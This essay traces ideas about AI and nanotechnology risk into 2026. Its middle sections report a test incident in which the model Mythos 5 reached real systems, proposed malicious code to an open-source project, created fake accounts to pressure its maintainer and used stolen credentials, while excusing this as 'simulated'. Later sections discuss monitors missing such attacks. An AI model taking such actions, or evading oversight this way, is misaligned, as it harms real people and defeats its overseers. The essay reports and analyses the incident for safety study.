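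Yudkowsky once imagined a scenario in which an AI learned to predict how proteins fold and had molecular nanotechnology about a week later. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins, and six years later nobody has an assembler. This suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle to nanotechnology. It is not a fair test of the one-week estimate, because AlphaFold does only one job, while the AI in the scenario could also plan and send emails.

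AI therefore came first without anyone having to rush it past nanotechnology. This does not prove that the fear of being overtaken was foolish in 1999, since the outcome may have been lucky, but it is evidence that it was. Someone who had put the chance of an assembler by 2026 at 80 per cent gave only a 20 per cent chance to there being none, while someone who had put it at 10 per cent gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance.

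### Testing an AI's conscience

Yudkowsky preferred AI to nanotechnology because he thought an AI, unlike grey goo, could have a conscience. Nobody could check this in 1999, but some of the best evidence now comes from a safety test that went wrong.

On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to its incident report (AISI, 2026), staff began within minutes to review the activity of the agent they were testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and they stopped the tests. The agent was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and turned to the real project when its first attempts failed. It also created fake accounts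 to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI reported that the attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked because it thought everything was part of the exercise. They recreated the situation in a simulation, gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, and either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would do harm. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

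The model also gave bad reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, but never for thinking that they were real. A model that spends much of its existence in simulations has grounds for suspecting that it is in one, so its honest mistakes could also favour that conclusion. If nine in ten did, twenty in a row would have a 12 per cent chance, compared with one in a million if honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way. The model's failure to respond to the edited summary is therefore better evidence against honest confusion than the lopsided mistakes, because the model reached the convenient conclusion even when it had been given the facts.

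A conscience must at least recognise that an act is wrong and hold the agent back from it. In these tests Mythos 5 could often recognise that an act was wrong when asked, but this did not reliably change what it did. Yudkowsky noticed a similar gap in 2002, when he gave up the belief that a mind clever enough to know what is good would pursue it.

Other models behaved better, which supports his original claim. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Replicators could not be trained to behave so differently. If training accounts for much of the difference between the models, developers can improve an AI's conduct, although they would still have to know when they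 had improved it enough.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes Anthropic's statement that its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions. AISI likewise found that newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may come partly from good character and partly from models behaving well because they think they are being tested, and a lower attack rate in a test cannot separate the two.

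AISI ran the model without the filters that protect the public, and Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have flagged the behaviour. The tests covered only cybersecurity, where developers usually train models to keep looking for a way in. AISI also cautioned that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions. Still, AISI found similar problems in models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

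The models' behavior had been more excusable in four earlier cases that Anthropic reviewed, in which they reached the real internet during tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, described by Kumari, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Security scanners installed the package, and the model used the credentials it obtained to get into a real security company's database. Anthropic said that the model kept treating the environment as a simulation despite evidence to the contrary. A second scan, covering 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

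AISI recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real fault even if the model has written that nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that adopts this belief whenever it is useful, whatever the evidence, would also adopt it outside the laboratory.

### Safe because not yet capable

If an AI's conscience is unreliable, its makers need another reason to think it safe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or good training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently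 ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

This review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR judged that people could still cope with the models of July 2026 largely because those models were weak. That does not ease den Otter's earlier worry about stronger AI, which was that people could not hide from a hostile superintelligence or fight it.

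A model that is safe because it is weak also becomes less safe with each improvement, and improvements were arriving at nearly twice the earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a separate danger, that AI might speed up AI research until nobody could manage the results. With much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this danger.

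### Early forms of the old dangers

People could once only imagine the dangers of molecular weapons and superintelligence. In a 2017 paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann connected them to dangers that already existed. They treat biotechnology as part of nanotechnology in the broad sense because it uses molecular machines of the kinds found in nature. Hacking is likewise a small part of what a general AI could do. A world that could withstand any attack with advanced nanotechnology could therefore also withstand a biological attack, and a world safe from general AI would also be safe from hackers.

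Defense against engineered viruses is a minimum test of readiness for weapons made of diamond, because anyone who cannot stop the simpler attack is certainly not ready for the harder one. A country might still stop every engineered virus and fall to a diamond weapon.

By this measure the preparations looked poor in 2017. Peterson and colleagues pointed out that most of the techniques for building secure computers had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world had built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on insecure foundations and was unwilling to start again. They expected a serious breach to make matters worse, because frightened organisations would spend more on the familiar methods that had just failed them. They proposed instead to let secure systems grow inside the existing ones, much as building codes require owners to reinforce old houses against earthquakes when they renovate.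 The incidents of 2026 suggest that this has not gone far enough. Besides the attacks by Mythos 5, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and Meta's Muse Spark exploited a flaw in a real website and altered its database.

For biological and molecular weapons, the paper concentrates on how to watch small laboratories without building a police state. It favours an automatic network that shows nothing to any human unless somebody trips an alarm that everyone agreed on beforehand. The US National Security Agency once had a somewhat similar system, ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with one that lacked those protections. Such a system is therefore possible, but a government may not choose it.

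Peterson and colleagues wanted to apply the same idea to Drexler's active shield. Engineers could design and simulate the shield in public, well before anyone could build it, and all countries would then switch it on together. Its parts would monitor one another and the world, and would act against any part that misbehaved. This would reduce the suspicion that Gubrud feared would arise when one country found another's machines on its territory. The plan would not help much if nanotechnology arrived suddenly, because it depends on a long gap between understanding the machines and being able to make them.

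### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists revived the fear of runaway replicators, this time living ones, by warning in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

The reversal matters because living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape:

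- Immune systems might fail to notice mirror bacteria, or respond too weakly to stop them, in people, animals and plants alike.
- The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators could not digest them.
- Much ordinary food would be useless to them, but they could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol.

Mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria, but they might spread widely because so little would eat them. Ordinary bacteria, jokingly described as grey goo that already exists, have not taken over the world partly because everything else evolved alongside them. Mirror bacteria would escape many of the restraints that resulted.

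Mirror bacteria would also stay below the heat limit that Freitas relied on, because an infection can kill people without consuming the biosphere. His fastest replicators would reach that limit at about 50 million tons. If one gram of mirror bacteria were enough to kill a person, 8,000 tons would be enough to kill eight billion people, and satellites watching for hot spots would not detect them.

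Chemists had already made mirror proteins and short mirror strands of DNA, but the scientists thought a whole mirror cell was at least a decade away and would need heavy investment. Capable AI could shorten that timeline.

The response resembled what Bill Joy had asked for in 2000. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, a leading member, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. Max More had objected that Joy's proposal required everyone to give up the same research, and that the chance of this was practically zero. The chance is much better for mirror bacteria, because few laboratories could do the work and a mirror organism is likely to bring little profit. Chemists can still make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that resist digestion, without making anything alive. With AI, whoever carries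 on stands to make enormous profits.

### Nanotechnology as something AI would bring

By 2025 the writers most worried about AI no longer treated nanotechnology as a rival danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book includes molecular machines among the things a superintelligence might build. This develops the view in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, though the case depends less on any one route. The book compares the situation to playing chess against a far better opponent. You can predict that you will lose, but you can't predict your opponent's moves, because if you could, you would play just as well.

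The comparison with chess is persuasive only if superior skill is as decisive in the real world as it is on a chessboard. Chess has fixed rules, no hidden information and no need to wait for experiments, so skill almost entirely determines who wins. In the real world, an intelligent adversary would also need materials, energy and time. Someone who thinks these needs would severely constrain a superintelligence can accept the point about chess and still doubt the conclusion.

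Treating nanotechnology as AI's tool also changes how the risks add up. The 2008 Oxford survey put the chance of each causing extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of extinction from at least one is about 9.8 per cent. But if four-fifths of the risk from molecular weapons comes from weapons that a hostile AI would design, the figure for AI already includes that part, and the total is about 6 per cent. Making AI safe would then also remove most of the danger from nanotechnology.

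In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argued that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade or less. The resulting problems they listed included not only AI takeover but also new biological weapons, swarms of drones, atomically precise manufacturing, the concentration of power, and the treatment of digital minds that may deserve rights.

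Human institutions would not speed up to match. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. At ten times the pace, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had about 31 hours to resolve it. An arms-control treaty that takes five years to negotiate would come too late if AI had brought a weapon from ten years away to within one.

This complicates Bostrom's earlier hope that a superintelligence would shorten the dangerous interval before a shield was ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse described a scenario in which such intervals are also shorter, but many come at once, and some may begin before any AI is trustworthy enough to help. They therefore argued that people cannot leave every problem for a safe superintelligence to solve later. For example, people have to decide who will control the first powerful systems before those systems exist.

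How much progress would accelerate depends on how much of it consists of thinking. New drugs would still have to be tested in people, and factories would still have to be built. The technologies least affected by such delays would come first, and these may include hacking software and pathogen designs. Defences that require construction, such as better ventilation in every building, would take longer.

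### Slowing AI so that people can catch up

Den Otter wanted to delay AI until people could upload. The LessWrong essay *A Path to Human Autonomy*, from late 2024, argues for the same order in more detail. It claims that only digital minds could keep up with an AI that improves itself, so some of those minds should be people, or at least share human values. Like an AI, they could copy themselves, run fast, return to saved states and grow more intelligent. A rogue AI would then have to overtake digital minds that had started earlier, not only unchanged biological humans.

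Meanwhile, governments would have to hold AI back. The essay rejects the simplest method, a pause in the largest training runs, because the idle researchers would look for better algorithms. When the pause ended, the next large run might produce a far more capable model. The essay favors having the government take over the leading laboratories and put their researchers on a single project. Bureaucracy would slow the work, secrets would be easier to keep, and nobody outside would get the models. Within the project, AI would remain an obedient tool with narrow abilities.

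The author acknowledges that whoever ran the project might gain power over everyone else, and that American democracy might not survive a president who controlled it. The author jokes about giving control to Switzerland, then admits to not trusting Swiss officials with it either.

The timetable is a more basic problem. The essay asks its readers to prepare for AI that can do nearly all computer work and begin to improve itself by about 2029. It expects nationalisation to gain two or perhaps three years, so until 2032. But it does not expect the first complete scan of a human brain until the mid-2030s, with a working emulation a couple of years later. That leaves a gap of about five years before the first upload runs, let alone gets a head start. Even the date for the scan is ambitious, because going from a cubic millimetre in 2025 to a whole human brain in 2035 would require researchers to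 map about four times as much each year as the year before.

The plan might close the gap by using tool AI to speed up brain research, as the essay expects, or to help the government find and stop AI projects elsewhere, which would extend the delay. Both uses require an AI that is already very useful and still safe. The surveillance would also raise the problem of Bostrom's Panopticon, since a government able to find every forbidden program would be very hard to remove.

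Even a real head start might not last. Suppose careful digital people double their abilities only once a year because they test every change to protect their values, and they are ten doublings ahead when somebody releases a careless AI that doubles its abilities every three months. The AI gains three doublings a year on them and catches up in three years and four months. The digital people could stay ahead by taking more risks with their own minds, but they might then, in the essay's words, "become the very monsters they were trying to defend against". They would do better to stop the AI while it was still weak, which again depends on finding it.

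People who want to slow AI do not have to support uploading. In 2026, after AI agents hacked several outside systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown among the leading companies. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump opposed it. A slowdown that gives safety researchers another year could be worthwhile even if it never leads to uploading. But uploading needs a delay of a decade or more, and a voluntary agreement among competitors is unlikely to hold that long.

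### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky, Max More, Anders Sandberg and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians mailing list, met online to debate AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer is openly pro-AI, describes the debate.

Yudkowsky and More had almost swapped positions. In 1999 Yudkowsky was hurrying to build a superintelligence, and More thought it better to improve human minds than to create independent ones. In 2026 Yudkowsky held that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and More stressed the danger of doing without it. More's reason, unchanged since the dispute with Joy, was that everyone alive is dying of old age and advanced AI might prevent that.

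Yudkowsky based his argument on the fact that companies train language models instead of designing them, so nobody can inspect a model to determine its goals. He now considered Friendly AI, the project he had worked on for years, a failure. Some of the others replied that language models may only be tools for building something better, perhaps a system whose reasoning people could follow. This would be a good outcome, but people would first have to trust opaque models to help design it.

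The Mindplex writer makes a different objection, that every complicated mind is opaque, including those of our friends. People do trust friends without inspecting their brains, but they have a lifetime's experience of how humans behave, and no friend is powerful enough to do much harm to everyone. Neither point applies to a superintelligence of a new kind. Salamon had used the first, our experience of human behaviour, to argue in favour of uploads.

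More and his allies preferred what engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes, to a demand for perfect safety. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if they fail independently, but still one in ten if the same attacks get past all of them. The Mythos 5 incident gives some reason to worry about such shared failures. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's bad reasoning made the attack look justified. Safeguards of different kinds, such as a physical lack of internet access, are less likely to share that weakness.

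Somebody also suggested that merging with AI, or using it to enhance human brains, might be safer. Yudkowsky was sceptical. He has been more supportive of making biological people more intelligent while AI research is halted, an idea he was already recommending in 2002. The distinction makes sense from his point of view, because a brain that depends on an AI inherits the AI's flaws.

The participants also discussed what to do if a country builds superintelligence regardless. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would count humanity's survival as a success, even if it took a conventional war. Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2002 for countries that insisted on building assemblers. Data centres are much easier targets than a hidden molecular laboratory, because they are huge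 and use a lot of electricity. But dangerous AI may not always require them. If better algorithms cut the computing power it needs by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today could manage with 1,000 in a little over four years. A treaty that lasted longer than that would have to restrict research as well as data centres, and research is much harder to detect from the air.
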